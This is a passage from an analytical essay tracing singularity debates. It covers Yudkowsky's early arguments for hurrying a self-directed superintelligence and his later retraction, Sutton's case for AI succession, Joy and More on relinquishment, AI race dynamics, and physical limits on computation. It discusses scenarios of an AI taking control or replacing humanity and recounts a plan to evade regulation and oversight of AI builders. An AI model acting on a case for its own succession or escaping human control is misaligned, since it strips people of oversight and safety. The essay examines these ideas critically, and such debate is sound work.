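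Nielsen doubted in his 1998 comment that a superintelligence would necessarily take control. He remarked that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president, and that humans and bacteria can both claim to be the dominant species on Earth because they mostly occupy different niches. The good that Yudkowsky hoped for would require a superintelligence with both power and an interest in it. It could use that power for any goal it had, good or bad, so this step adds to the case for building one only if the earlier steps hold.

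### The advice not to give an AI goals

If a machine can work out what is good, its makers don't need to tell it. Yudkowsky went further at the end of the 1998 comment, calling it "a hideously bad idea" to program an AI with arbitrary goals, whatever the goals were. He considered this unsafe because a goal such as "serve humans" is a set of symbols in a program, and their meaning may drift as the AI rewrites itself. "Humans" could come to mean robots, and "serve" could come to mean exterminate. The AI would still pursue the goal, because the goal never rested on reasoning and a failure of reasoning would not remove it.

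His alternative was an interim goal system. The AI would start without any fixed purpose. It would reason that an ultimate good may exist, that it does not yet know what the good is, and that becoming more intelligent would help it find out. All its actions would depend on that chain of reasoning. If the reasoning went wrong, he argued, the AI would have no goal left and would become inert. For the same reason, he told programmers never to lie to an AI, and never to try to control it except with "truthful logic". He wrote that an AI told that two and two make five will prove that five equals zero.

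Yudkowsky was right to worry that the words in a goal might not keep their meaning. But faulty reasoning can also reach a definite wrong answer instead of breaking down, and an AI that had derived a terrible goal from a bad argument would pursue it as steadily as if a programmer had typed it in.

The search for the good would also use up resources, because more intelligence takes more computing hardware, and hardware takes matter and energy. Yudkowsky himself thought the Earth and Sun might be reshaped into computing elements on the day of the singularity. An AI that followed the interim goal might therefore use up the planet, and everyone on it, before finding out whether that was wrong.

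### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky recalls that in 2000 he thought he had proved that building a superintelligence is right if anything is, and therefore that nobody had a legitimate conflict of interest over the project. Then it occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life is meaningless, which would give them a motive to oppose his project and support one that respected their wish. One of them was probably Brian Atkins, who was paying for Yudkowsky's institute, and Yudkowsky felt that someone who helps you out of altruism should not have cause to regret it. At first he took the problem for a small flaw in his argument and tried to repair it.

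So he set out to design a fallback morality, for use only if superintelligences did not derive their own motives from pure logic. He now thinks his reasons were unimportant, but the work made him ask for the first time how anyone would write a morality into a program without relying on the machine to discover it.

By April 2001, when Yudkowsky revised the *Principles*, he had partly retreated. He recalled having once been sure that a superintelligent mind would be super-ethical, and now marked this as "probably true". He marked as "unknown" whether its ethics would look to us like kindness and love. The two could differ, because the true morality might not favour human beings. If no objective morality existed, he would choose a future of endless growth for every person. But he still held that humanity might share the goal of a singularity even if everyone knew that it would exterminate them.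 He called this the "Shiva-Singularity", and thought that dying in the creation of something better was less pointless than dying of old age, though he did not explain how people would know that it was better.

*Creating Friendly AI*, which followed in June, reversed the advice of 1998. It was about how to build an AI that benefits humans and does not harm them, even after it has improved itself far beyond the human level. Yudkowsky ruled out any method that relies on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because it would fail in the long run. He still kept some of his old trust in the machine's judgement, writing that a truly perfect Friendly AI would do the friendly thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was.

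He discussed a sceptic's example in which an AI asked to solve a mathematical problem turns the solar system into computers, killing everyone. The example disturbs people, he wrote, because they all know that such behaviour is unfriendly. He suggested that if an AI fully understood the complicated judgement behind that knowledge, its designers might not need to compromise. In Bostrom's view, understanding would not be enough, because the AI might know that its makers would call the act unfriendly and do it anyway, unless they had also made it care.

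Yudkowsky fully reversed his position in late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he says that he looked back at his 1997 proposals and saw that, so far as they were coherent at all, they would have killed everyone. He had told himself that he was allowing for the risk of a basic mistake, but the possibility had never seemed real to him. He had compared his project with its rivals, as if being the best of them would make it safe. He now decided that he was not ready to write code and had to stop, although saying so would hurt his standing among AI researchers. *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* addresses his excuse that time was short. He had wanted to hurry partly because he feared that nanotechnology weapons would arrive first, and he concluded that haste does not lower the standard a builder has to meet.

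Yudkowsky still hoped that greater intelligence could help people find out what is good. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he proposed that a Friendly AI should aim at what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. This search starts from human wishes, which were set aside as arbitrary in the 1998 argument. He also suggested that "Really Powerful Optimization Process", which does not imply wisdom, would be a more accurate name for the machine than "artificial intelligence".

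Yudkowsky now disowns everything he wrote up to and including 2002, calling it "completely obsolete". His retraction alone proves little, since people sometimes abandon good arguments. But readers can check that the 1998 text doesn't explain why an intelligence that knew what was good would act on it.

### Whether AI may rightly succeed us

Others still defend the idea that AI may rightly take humanity's place, but on different grounds. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, is known for his work on reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and reward. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons for thinking that succession by AI is inevitable. He argued that no government or organisation gives humanity a single view of how to run the world, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works,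 that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time. Patel accepted all four. They do not imply that the outcome will be good, and Sutton agreed that it could be bad.

Sutton bases his case for welcoming it on a view of cosmic history in which the universe began with dust and went on to stars, then to planets that can give rise to life, and now to designed beings. Humans, animals and plants are replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas designed minds would understand themselves and could change themselves deliberately. Sutton thinks people should be proud of starting this transition, and that we can choose whether to regard the new minds as our offspring. In the abstract of his February 2026 talk *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) called AI the universe's inevitable next big step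 and said people should embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

In 1998 Yudkowsky tried to show that the new minds would be right about what is good. Sutton makes no such attempt. When Patel spoke of giving AI good values, Sutton asked whether there are any universal values on which everyone can agree. This doubt creates a problem for his own case, because he invited listeners to step back from the human standpoint and take that of the universe. If no values are universal, designed minds do not rank above replicators from that standpoint. The ranking is Sutton's own, and he can't point to any mistake made by people who rank them differently.

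A series on Daniel Faggella's podcast *The Trajectory*, which includes the episode *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place* with Sutton as guest, asks how people should define and create a "worthy successor". The word "worthy" implies that some successors would not be, so greater intelligence alone would not qualify a mind to replace us. Somebody would also have to set the standard before the successor exists, with only human judgement to rely on.

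Patel questioned whether kinship with AIs is a reason to trust them. Calling them our descendants does not settle much, he argued, because the Nazis were human too, and we would worry about handing power to a future generation of Nazis. Sutton answered that most people have never had much influence over nation states or atomic weapons, and that humanity's record is poor enough to make him open to change. Patel replied that a Russian unhappy with the tsar in the 1900s had reason to want change, but would still have wanted to know what kind was on offer before supporting it, since it could be the Bolshevik Revolution.

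Patel compared giving AI values to raising children. Parents do not agree on the true morality, and sensible ones do not plan their children's careers in detail, but they can still teach them to be honest and to refuse to do harm. He thought this might be a reasonable target for AI. Meeting it would require much less of the builders than developing a theory of the ultimate good, and unlike the 1998 plan, it doesn't leave the machine to find its own values. But it assumes that the teaching works on a mind quite unlike a child's.

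Sutton accepted the idea of teaching general principles and added that any change should be voluntary. That condition is hard to reconcile with his account of why succession will happen, in which the most intelligent minds gain power whether or not anyone else agrees.

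## Whether it is inevitable, and whether it must come before other dangers

Yudkowsky had a second argument for hurrying, which did not depend on whether a superintelligence would know what is good. He expected that within about ten years people would have weapons that could kill everyone, and he thought a greater intelligence was the best hope of preventing their use. This argument requires only that a singularity be better than extinction and arrive before those weapons are used. Others argued for going along with a singularity because nobody could stop it. Some enthusiasts used both arguments, although someone who is sure that an event will happen anyway seems to have no reason to work for it.

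### Pursuing a singularity, as distinct from expecting one

A person who predicts a singularity thinks it will probably happen, but may dread it. A person who permits one chooses not to oppose it. Steering means trying to influence what kind of singularity it will be, perhaps while hoping that it comes late. Deliberate pursuit means acting to make a singularity happen when it otherwise might not, or to make it happen sooner. Vinge predicted a singularity and wanted to steer it, but he did not campaign for it to come early.

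An earlier definition, which was not Yudkowsky's, described a Singularitarian as someone who advocates the idea that technological progress will cause a singularity. In his *Principles* of 2000, Yudkowsky changed the term to mean someone who acts to make one more likely. Four of his nine principles define the term, and a person can reject any of the other five and still be a Singularitarian. One of the four only states the subject, which is the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. The other three are Activism, Ultratechnology and Globalism.

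Activism requires a Singularitarian to look for chances to help and to create them where none exist. Yudkowsky scored activism by degree, giving 25 per cent for helping when a chance turns up, 50 for looking for chances and 80 for full-scale planning. He admitted that for many members activism might mean waiting for something to do.

Ultratechnology is the principle that a singularity is a natural event that people cause by building things. He distinguished technology, such as pressing a button, from magic, such as chanting a spell. He also did not want the word "singularity" to cover destiny, meaning an event that will happen regardless of what anyone does. Members could have religious motives as long as they kept them out of the engineering.

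Globalism requires a Singularitarian to want a singularity for humanity as a whole and to share whatever fate it brings. Someone who hopes to be the first person uploaded and leave everyone else behind does not qualify. A Singularitarian may believe that the first group to build an AI will control the universe, but must then be willing to let another Singularitarian build it.

### The argument of the Plan

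Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Plan to Singularity*, worked out what such a person should do. He was describing how to change the future, he explained, and not predicting it. For the purposes of the plan, success meant the existence of at least one greater-than-human mind with enough power to prevent a catastrophe. Failure meant any event that destroyed all intelligent life in the solar system. His argument has five steps:

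1. At the present rate of progress, somebody will develop molecular nanotechnology by about 2010.
2. Nanotechnology will lead to a war that could kill everyone.
3. A superintelligence could prevent that war.
4. Among the routes to superintelligence, only a seed AI can be ready in time.
5. So people who want humanity to survive should build a seed AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005.

The dates come from an appendix, in which he estimated when each technology would arrive if work continued at its current pace and none of the others arrived first. He put nanotechnology at 2010, AI at 2020 and uploading at 2040. He thought money and effort could speed up AI fairly easily, so a determined project might close the ten-year gap with nanotechnology. He chose AI because he thought closing the thirty-year gap for uploading was basically impossible.

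He started his estimate for nanotechnology from Drexler's forecast of 2015, which the magazine *Wired* printed in 1995. He turned this into a range, with a 95 per cent chance of arrival between 2002 and 2020 and even odds by 2012. After reports of breakthroughs and large investments, he moved the even-odds date to 2010 or earlier. He wanted AI by 2005 because nanotechnology might well come early. He called all these numbers best guesses and did not explain how he reached most of them.

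The second step has the least support. He expected powerful organisations to develop the military uses of nanotechnology as fast as they could, and then use them for blackmail or attack. He argued that nanoweapons lack the built-in features of nuclear weapons that make war unlikely. But he also said that he found it difficult to picture how the world would descend into chaos, and he could find no account of the stages nanotechnology would go through or what each stage would make possible. This is a reason to be worried and unsure, but it does not justify his statement in the *Principles* that nanotechnology would "inevitably" lead to a short war across the whole planet.

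The third step needs a superintelligence that is able and willing to protect people. Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was in no position to be picky about what kind of singularity it got. He based this on a method he called navigation, in which a planner multiplies each outcome's probability by its value, adds the results and picks the action with the highest total. In his example, one action gives a 50 per cent chance of a singularity and a 30 per cent chance of nanotechnological war, while another gives a 45 per cent chance of a singularity and a 20 per cent chance of war.

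He did not give values for the outcomes, but suppose a singularity is worth 100, a war −100 and anything else 0. The first action then has an expected value of 50 − 30 = 20, and the second has 45 − 20 = 25. The second is better, even though it makes a singularity less likely.

This sum is flawed because it gives every singularity the same value. If half of all hurried singularities killed everyone, their harm would cancel the benefit of the rest, and making a singularity more likely would gain nothing. The plan was therefore weakest on whether Yudkowsky knew how to build an AI that would not kill people, the question that made him reverse his position two years later.

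He also had to explain why he didn't simply campaign against nanotechnology. In the *Principles*, he gave several reasons:

- If Western democracies slowed their research, rogue states or terrorists would develop nanotechnology instead.
- A public frightened into regulating nanotechnology would go on to regulate AI.
- Some transhumanists believed the opposite of what he did, that nanotechnology was the key to the future and AI would exterminate humanity. If each camp sabotaged the other, both would lose to people who had given the matter less thought.
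- Nobody could be sure that AI would not turn out to need hardware that only nanotechnology could supply.

He did favour stopping dangerous technologies from spreading once they existed, as governments try to do with nuclear weapons.

He also thought that postponing the decision was pointless. He wrote that someone would eventually create either a superweapon or a superintelligence: "We can only choose which will come first." A delay would leave the next generation with the same choice, while many people now living died of old age. All four of his grandparents were alive, and he wanted them to go on living. The argument against delay assumes that nobody would use the extra time to learn how to build a superintelligence safely.

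The plan also covered losing the race. Yudkowsky proposed designing survival stations that people could launch into space before the fighting started, and storing knowledge of AI where it would outlast a nuclear war, perhaps in Australia. He thought the best preparation was to design a "brute force" seed AI in advance, which would make up for its lack of intelligence by searching through far more possibilities. Its makers would switch it on as soon as nanotechnology produced computers powerful enough to run it.

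### The institute and its opponents

The plan called for a nonprofit organisation, and in July 2000 Yudkowsky and his supporters founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He had estimated that it would need about $100,000 to start and $300,000 to be sure of lasting three years. He expected most of its long-run funding to come from wealthy people in Silicon Valley. He did not want venture capital because he thought that investors would probably insist on keeping the designs private, and that one paid developer with a thousand volunteers would achieve more than ten paid developers.

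In the original plan, volunteers would write the core of the AI as free software. Companies would first use it for ordinary jobs such as finding bugs in programs, and an industry would develop to improve it further. The founding of the institute changed this, and he added a note to the document saying that much of the plan was obsolete. A better understanding of seed AI suggested that a private research team might manage the whole project, and the institute did not intend to share its code.

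His "nightmare scenario" was that the engineers would have a working seed AI ready to run and the board of directors would lose its nerve. The board might stop the project, or demand built-in rules of conduct like those in Isaac Asimov's robot stories, which he thought unworkable. He did not want the board, a government or even a vote of the whole planet to overrule the engineers. To protect them, he proposed letting staff leave and take the code and records to a new institute. But this would let staff bypass directors who had noticed a real danger as easily as directors who had panicked.

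He expected a large part of the public to react badly, some because of deep moral principles and others because they had learned their reactions from *Star Trek*. He thought it would be safest if politicians did not interfere and opponents of technology were worrying about something else, but he doubted that this could last. He thought Singularitarians should fight attempts to regulate AI and evade any regulations that passed. They should also keep copies of their work abroad and be ready to move the project to Australia or, if necessary, China. In an extreme case, they might have to work anonymously and underground.

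He also advised that publicity articles for newcomers should leave out the most shocking predictions but contain no lies. A writer who expected AIs to take the world apart molecule by molecule should not describe a few improved humans making scientific advances, because a reader who later learned the whole story would feel deceived.

These plans fit awkwardly with Globalism. Singularitarians would share everyone else's fate, but nobody else would have a say in it, and ideally most people would not hear about the project until it was over. But the plans support another of his claims, that bans drive research to places where nobody can watch it, because he was preparing to take his own research out of sight.

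### If it will happen anyway, why work for it?

Two years before the *Principles*, Yudkowsky claimed in his comment for Hanson's symposium that every intelligent species either goes through a singularity or dies out first, and that no deliberate action could make humanity an exception. This seems to conflict with activism. Effort makes sense only if it changes something, which could be when the singularity happens, whether it comes before or after other events, or how it turns out.

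Yudkowsky's own position passes this test, because he thought people would inevitably get either a superintelligence or a superweapon, but that their efforts could affect which. In the *Principles*, he argued that if humanity lasted another thousand years, somebody would build an AI or enhance a brain, whatever safeguards were in place. In a million years, even natural selection would produce a superintelligence. These arguments are plausible but do little to support his deadline. Even if a superintelligence must arrive within a thousand years, it could still wait fifty, so only the claim about nanotechnology gives a reason to hurry.

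Vinge was drawn to Yudkowsky's case and distrusted it for that reason. In his reply to the symposium, he noted that Yudkowsky had called the singularity both a "Good Thing" and close to inevitable. Many successful ideologies, he observed, had spread by pairing these two claims, whether or not the claims were true. He named no examples, but Marxism is an obvious one. He added that both claims are sometimes true, so his warning does not refute Yudkowsky. It is a reason to ask for separate evidence for each claim, since showing that something will happen does not show that it is good.

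In his comment, Brin saw three options for humanity: some form of singularity, or at least a move to a higher and more knowledgeable society; self-destruction; or a retreat to a more traditional way of life that discourages the kind of exploration that leads to either of the other two. He argued that people needed to become wiser quickly because weapons of mass destruction were spreading so fast. He called a singularity highly likely and the alternative too awful to accept. But an awful alternative is a reason to want a singularity, and it has no bearing on whether one will come.

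The first option is also broad. A society could become wiser and better informed without creating superhuman minds, which would fit Brin's description but not Vinge's. Vinge thought self-destruction quite plausible and suspected that the 1990s were only a short pause before such weapons became very widely available. He expected the traditional society to have its own fallen civilisations.

Talk of inevitability can also make people less willing to act. Sandberg had warned that people who saw the Transcension as inevitable felt helpless before it. Max More later said, in an exchange with the inventor Ray Kurzweil (*Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, More and Kurzweil 2002), that he expected a surge of change into a posthuman era but did not regard it as inevitable. It would take hard work, wisdom and luck, and a biological war or a cultural revolt against change might prevent it.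 He worried about a more cheerful kind of passivity among "Passive Singularitarians", who treat the singularity as salvation that other people will deliver. He already knew of advocates of longer life who apparently neglected exercise and diet because they trusted medicine to cure ageing before they died.

Kurzweil also disliked passivity, but he thought that halting technological progress was "essentially impossible". He argued that two world wars and the Great Depression had hardly affected the long-term trends, and that ethical or legal obstacles were like stones in a river, which the water flows around. The wars and the Depression show that progress can survive disruption, but not that it would survive a sustained effort by the major powers to stop one line of research. Nobody fought the world wars to stop technology, and the governments involved spent heavily on developing it.

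Vinge argues from competition that a country which forbids the work only lets another get there first. This argument is better because it explains why such an effort might never begin. It assumes that rivals cannot make an agreement and check that everyone keeps it.

### Joy's case for giving up dangerous technologies

Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, thought that they could. He accepted many of the enthusiasts' forecasts and concluded from them that people should stop. In his *Wired* essay *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) expected that by 2030 computers would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which might be enough for an intelligent robot. He thought the breakthrough to nanotechnological assemblers "quite likely within the next 20 years".

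His main concern was that a robot, an engineered organism or a nanomachine, unlike a bomb, could copy itself and get out of control. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information. The new technologies would mostly require knowledge, so a small group or even one person might be able to cause mass destruction.

Drexler had proposed a shield of nanomachines that would protect living things much as an immune system protects a body. Joy answered that such a shield could malfunction and attack the living things it was meant to protect, as an immune system does in an autoimmune disease. He thought that shields against the other two technologies would be at least as dangerous as the technologies themselves. In his view, the only realistic choice was relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain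 kinds of knowledge.

Joy cited biological weapons as a precedent for giving up a technology. The United States stopped developing them without waiting for other countries, because they took great effort to create but rogue nations or terrorists could then copy them easily. International conventions against biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993. Joy acknowledged that verification would be harder for the new technologies. Inspectors could detect nuclear tests, and most of the military work took place in national laboratories. Companies, however, were developing the new technologies for sale, and the same research could serve both peaceful and military ends. Inspection would have to be unprecedented in scale and would sacrifice some privacy and trade secrets, and scientists would need the courage to report violations.

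The precedent is weaker than Joy suggested. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention and then ran a huge secret biological weapons programme in breach of it. The American decision still made sense, because the United States did not need biological weapons to deter an attack. Whether the same reasoning applies to another technology depends on how much a country loses when a rival cheats.

More answered Joy within weeks in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He first argued that relinquishment could not work. Six billion people would never agree to give up technologies with such large medical and military benefits, and governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are terrifying and relatively easy to detect. He thought it would be worse for only some countries to give up the technologies than for none to, because that would disarm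 the responsible and leave the power with people full of hatred. He therefore wanted open societies to speed up their research while also working on defences.

His second objection was ethical. More compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that a person should believe in God because belief requires little sacrifice and the possible loss is infinite. He argued that Joy could make relinquishment look prudent only by treating the sacrifice as small. But the technologies might cure diseases that kill enormous numbers of people, and More regarded ageing and death as a "serial extinction" of humanity, one person at a time. Even if relinquishment improved the odds of survival, he would not necessarily support it, because he thought mere survival was not enough.

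He did accept voluntary limits on particular designs. Drexler had suggested nanomachines that stop working unless someone supplies an ingredient rarely found in nature, so any that escaped would soon fail. *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000) similarly argues that the technologies are inevitable and calls for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight.

More was right that Joy said little about the people who would die waiting for a cure. More's argument about disarmament is sound for a weapon that its owner controls, since a responsible country can use it to deter an irresponsible one. The argument is weaker for accidents, and weaker still for an AI that nobody can control. Such an AI would be as dangerous in an open society as anywhere else, and each developer who gave up the work would remove one chance for something to go wrong.

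### Changing the order

People might be able to influence which technologies come first without stopping all of them. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, used the term differential technological development for slowing down dangerous technologies, especially those that could cause extinction, and speeding up those that protect against them. A vaccine, for example, is far more useful if it exists before the engineered virus does. This does not require a permanent ban, because a delay of a few years is enough if the defence arrives in that time. Even someone who believes that all these technologies will come eventually can therefore have reason to influence their order.

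The principle seems at first to support Yudkowsky's plan. A friendly superintelligence could help people defend themselves against nanoweapons, but nanotechnology would do little to make a superintelligence friendly. It might even make matters worse by supplying the hardware for his brute-force seed AI, which people would then switch on in an emergency. If both technologies were certain to arrive, it would be better if the superintelligence came first.

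But hurrying a technology can also make it more dangerous. Suppose that other causes have a 0.5 per cent chance of destroying humanity each year, and that a safe superintelligence would end that risk. Getting it ten years earlier would avoid a risk of about 5 per cent, so hurrying is worthwhile only if it adds less than five percentage points to the chance that the superintelligence itself kills everyone. If the yearly risk is 0.05 per cent, the limit drops to half a percentage point.

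The result therefore depends on two numbers that nobody knows well. *Differential technological development*, a later analysis, reached a similar conclusion using a simple model and survey results. In that model, faster AI progress could easily reduce the total risk of extinction, but the answer was highly sensitive to quantities that are very hard to estimate, and other plausible values could reverse it.

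### The race that came instead

Yudkowsky's 95 per cent range for the arrival of nanotechnology and Joy's twenty-year forecast both ended in 2020, and nobody had built assemblers by then. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) still lists nanotechnology among the things that advanced AI might one day make possible. Yudkowsky was also wrong about the order, since he had expected nanotechnology to arrive ten years before AI unless somebody intervened.

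This removes the reason for Yudkowsky's deadline. Other dangers remained, including nuclear and biological weapons, but he had chosen 2005 and 2010 because of nanotechnology. The war that a superintelligence in 2005 was meant to protect people from did not come. The superintelligence would also have arrived less than three years after he decided that he was not ready to write one. He could not have known this in 2000, but his uncertainty about nanotechnology was a reason to use a much wider range of dates, which would have weakened the case for rushing.

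In 1998 Vinge thought that even a nuclear war would probably not slow technical progress much, but he counted a hard take-off during an arms race among the few things that could be truly deadly. He imagined two states with military programmes to build a superintelligence, each convinced that being first meant final victory. They spy on each other with ever better technology, and the race speeds up until, in the last hours, both sides take very big chances. He thought this might be "a real extinction event", and he hoped for a slow take-off because it would be much safer.

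A similar race has now begun, among companies as well as states. Its defenders argue much as Yudkowsky and More did. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), US Vice President Vance presented American leadership in AI as the only safeguard in a world of weaponised AI, and Google told the government that national security calls for a "pro-innovation approach". The paper disputes the assumption that a country becomes safer by developing powerful technology quickly and without safeguards, and warns that this may spread the technology beyond anyone's control.

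Yudkowsky's plan was for one technology to arrive before another, so winning the race would have removed the danger, at least if the AI was friendly. Today's competitors are all building the same technology, and each gives the others' speed as the reason for its own. For any one of them the argument may be correct, because slowing down alone achieves little if a reckless rival carries on. But every competitor can make the same argument, and if they all act on it, they will all have less time to make the technology safe. The proposals of 2025 and 2026 to pause or pace AI development are responses to this problem.

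*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes how the pressure might affect governments. Racing would make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research, and it would encourage secrecy, which would make it harder for the public to debate the risks. Programmers might loosen the restraints on their systems. Officials might accept a greater than 10% chance of losing control of an AI to avoid falling behind a rival.

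An experiment gives some support to that last worry. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that when people chose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race, falling behind made them more likely to choose unsafe development. Players in an experiment have far less at stake than a company or a government, so the size of the effect may not carry over. If the direction of the effect does carry over, a careful developer who speeds up to stay ahead will make the developers behind it less careful.

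## How fast, how densely and how cheaply matter can compute

A race to superintelligence is dangerous only if it could produce machines much more capable than people. If brains already computed about as well as matter can, there would be little to race for. Physicists have derived several limits on computation, and the extropians were discussing them by the late 1990s. *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (Sandberg, 1999) collects the main limits in a review of what very large computers could do.

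The Landauer limit is the least heat a computer can give off when it erases information. The Margolus-Levitin theorem limits how many steps a computer can take per second with a given amount of energy. The Bekenstein bound limits how much information a region of space can hold.

### The cost of erasing a bit

The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit turns at least kT ln 2 of energy into heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, T is the absolute temperature, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature, 300 K, the minimum is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules.

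Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, gives the reasoning behind it:

1. The basic laws of physics never carry two different states of a closed system into the same state. In principle, anyone who knew the final state exactly could work out the initial one.
2. Erasure seems to break this rule, because the bit ends as 0 whether it began as 0 or 1.
3. The difference between the two starting states must therefore survive somewhere else, such as in the motion of nearby molecules.
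4. Nobody can keep track of those molecules, so the entropy of the surroundings rises by at least k ln 2. At temperature T, that means heat of at least kT ln 2.

A megawatt can power at most about 3.5 × 10^26 bit erasures a second at room temperature, however good the engineering. Only a lower temperature raises this limit. In deep space, at about 3 K, an erasure could take a hundredth as much energy.

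Cooling a computer on Earth does not lower the minimum total energy needed to erase a bit, because a refrigerator has to pump the heat back up to the temperature of the surroundings. Even with an ideal refrigerator, the total is still kT ln 2 per erasure, with T at 300 K, and real refrigerators use more. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026) raises this objection against machines that run at 0.015 K.

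A real computer cannot quite reach the limit, even in principle. *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (2026) explains that the system would have to stay in equilibrium throughout the erasure, which would take infinitely long. Any erasure that finishes in a finite time uses more energy than the limit, and faster erasures use more still.

### How many steps a second

Margolus and Levitin proved in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* that a physical system takes at least h/4E seconds to move from one state to a fully distinct one. Here h is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10^-34 joule-seconds, and E is the system's average energy above the lowest it can have. Two states are fully distinct if a measurement can always tell them apart, and each step of a computation has to take the machine between two such states.

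The proof starts from the fact that a quantum state is a sum of components, each with a definite energy and each oscillating at a rate proportional to that energy. The system reaches a fully distinct state when its components have drifted far enough out of step to cancel. If the average energy is low, they drift slowly. An older theorem used the spread of the energies, which can be enormous even when the average is small, so it didn't limit how fast a system with a given average energy could change. Margolus and Levitin established that limit by using the average instead.

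Sandberg writes the maximum rate as 2E/h, while Lloyd's formula works out at 4E/h. Both come from the same theorem. For a system that cycles through N distinct states, Margolus and Levitin found that each step takes at least:

(N − 1)/N × h/2E

With two states, the minimum time per step is h/4E, so a bit can flip back and forth up to 4E/h times a second. As the number of states grows, the minimum time approaches h/2E, so a machine that keeps moving to new states can run at only about half that rate. Lloyd uses the faster rate because he adds up the flips of individual logic gates. Sandberg considers a long sequence of states and finds that each extra joule of energy adds at most 3 × 10^33 operations a second.

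Under the theorem, spreading the same energy over twice as many gates halves the speed of each gate, so the total number of operations per second stays the same.

The energy in this theorem only has to be present and need not turn into heat, just as a swinging pendulum has energy without using it up. People have often confused having energy with turning it into heat. Sandberg quotes Landauer's complaint that people publish E = h/t, which anyone can write on a napkin, as a limit on power.

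### How much a region can hold

The Bekenstein bound rests on a similar argument from quantum mechanics. A region of limited size and energy gives its contents a limited range of positions and momenta. Quantum uncertainty prevents anyone from dividing that range into arbitrarily fine parts, because nobody could tell neighbouring parts apart. The region therefore has a finite number of distinguishable states and can store a finite number of bits, at most:

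2πER / (ħc ln 2)

R is the radius of the region, E its energy including the energy of its mass, c the speed of light, and ħ is h/2π. The limit is about 2.6 × 10^43 bits per kilogram of mass per metre of radius. In Sandberg's examples, a proton could hold at most 44 bits, a hydrogen atom about four million bits, and a kilogram in a one-litre sphere 1.6 × 10^42 bits.

Sandberg's figure for the whole solar system, 3.8 × 10^83 bits, is too low by a factor of a thousand. He used a radius of 7.375 × 10^9 metres, which is well inside the orbit of Mercury. Pluto's greatest distance from the Sun is about 7.4 billion kilometres, so he probably mistook kilometres for metres. The correct figure is about 3.8 × 10^86 bits. Ćirković and Radujkov, in *On the Maximal Quantity of Processed Information in the Physical Eschatological Context*, give the bound as 5.13 × 10^71 bits per solar mass per centimetre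 of radius, which leads to the same result.

Ćirković and Radujkov also calculate that a civilisation could process about 7 × 10^69 bits if it turned the entire mass of a planetary system like ours into energy and used the Landauer minimum energy per bit at the temperature of deep space. On those assumptions, it would run out of energy after processing a vanishingly small fraction of the memory that the Bekenstein bound permits, so it could not use the rest.

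### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

Lloyd, an engineer at MIT, applied these limits to a one-kilogram, one-litre computer that he called the "ultimate laptop".

By Einstein's equation E = mc², a kilogram of matter has an energy of 9.0 × 10^16 joules. If all of that energy goes into computing, multiplying it by four and dividing by Planck's constant, h, gives a speed of about 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second.

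Lloyd estimated the memory from the number of states a litre of pure radiation with that energy could be in, and obtained 2.1 × 10^31 bits. This is tens of billions of times less than the Bekenstein bound allows, but it is more realistic. Each bit could change about 10^19 times a second.

Nobody could build this machine, for three reasons:

- Its matter would have to turn entirely into energy. The memory would then be a plasma at roughly a billion kelvin, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion or a small piece of the Big Bang. No known material could contain it.
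- Somebody would have to control that plasma precisely enough to make it follow a program. Designers of quantum computers keep energies and temperatures low because control is so difficult.
- The machine would have to get rid of its errors as heat. Even if fewer than one operation in ten billion went wrong, about 4 × 10^26 watts would have to pass through its surface. This is roughly the power output of the Sun.

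Lloyd concluded that heat alone would require a computer to run below the maximum speed. He also considered squeezing the kilogram into a black hole, which would compute at the same speed but have its memory reduced to 3.8 × 10^16 bits, exactly the Bekenstein bound for an object that small. Physicists did not have the theory of quantum gravity needed to determine whether anyone could program a black hole or read its output.

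Clark (2000) posted the paper's closing lines to the extropians four days after it appeared in *Nature*. Lloyd had calculated that computers would match the ultimate laptop in only 250 years if they kept improving at the rate of Moore's law, though he thought this highly unlikely. The laptop is a useful upper bound on the performance of any one-kilogram machine, if known physics is right, but it is a poor guide to what people could make.

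### What ordinary matter could do

Lloyd also considered a kilogram of matter that stays solid, which contains about 10^25 atomic nuclei. If each nucleus stored one bit and could change it 10^15 times a second, the machine would perform about 10^40 operations a second. This is tens of billions of times slower than the ultimate laptop, but 10^30 times faster than the laptops of 2000.

Sandberg's figures are closer to an engineering estimate. He used Drexler's design for molecular memory, in which a hydrogen or fluorine atom at a particular place on a carbon chain stands for 0 or 1. Drexler estimated about ten atoms per bit, allowing for packing and the parts that read the memory. Sandberg converted this to roughly 5 × 10^21 bits per cubic centimetre. (Diamond has about 1.8 × 10^23 atoms in that volume, so ten atoms per bit would give about 1.8 × 10^22 bits.) At Sandberg's density, a litre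 would hold about 5 × 10^24 bits, four million times less than Lloyd's plasma.

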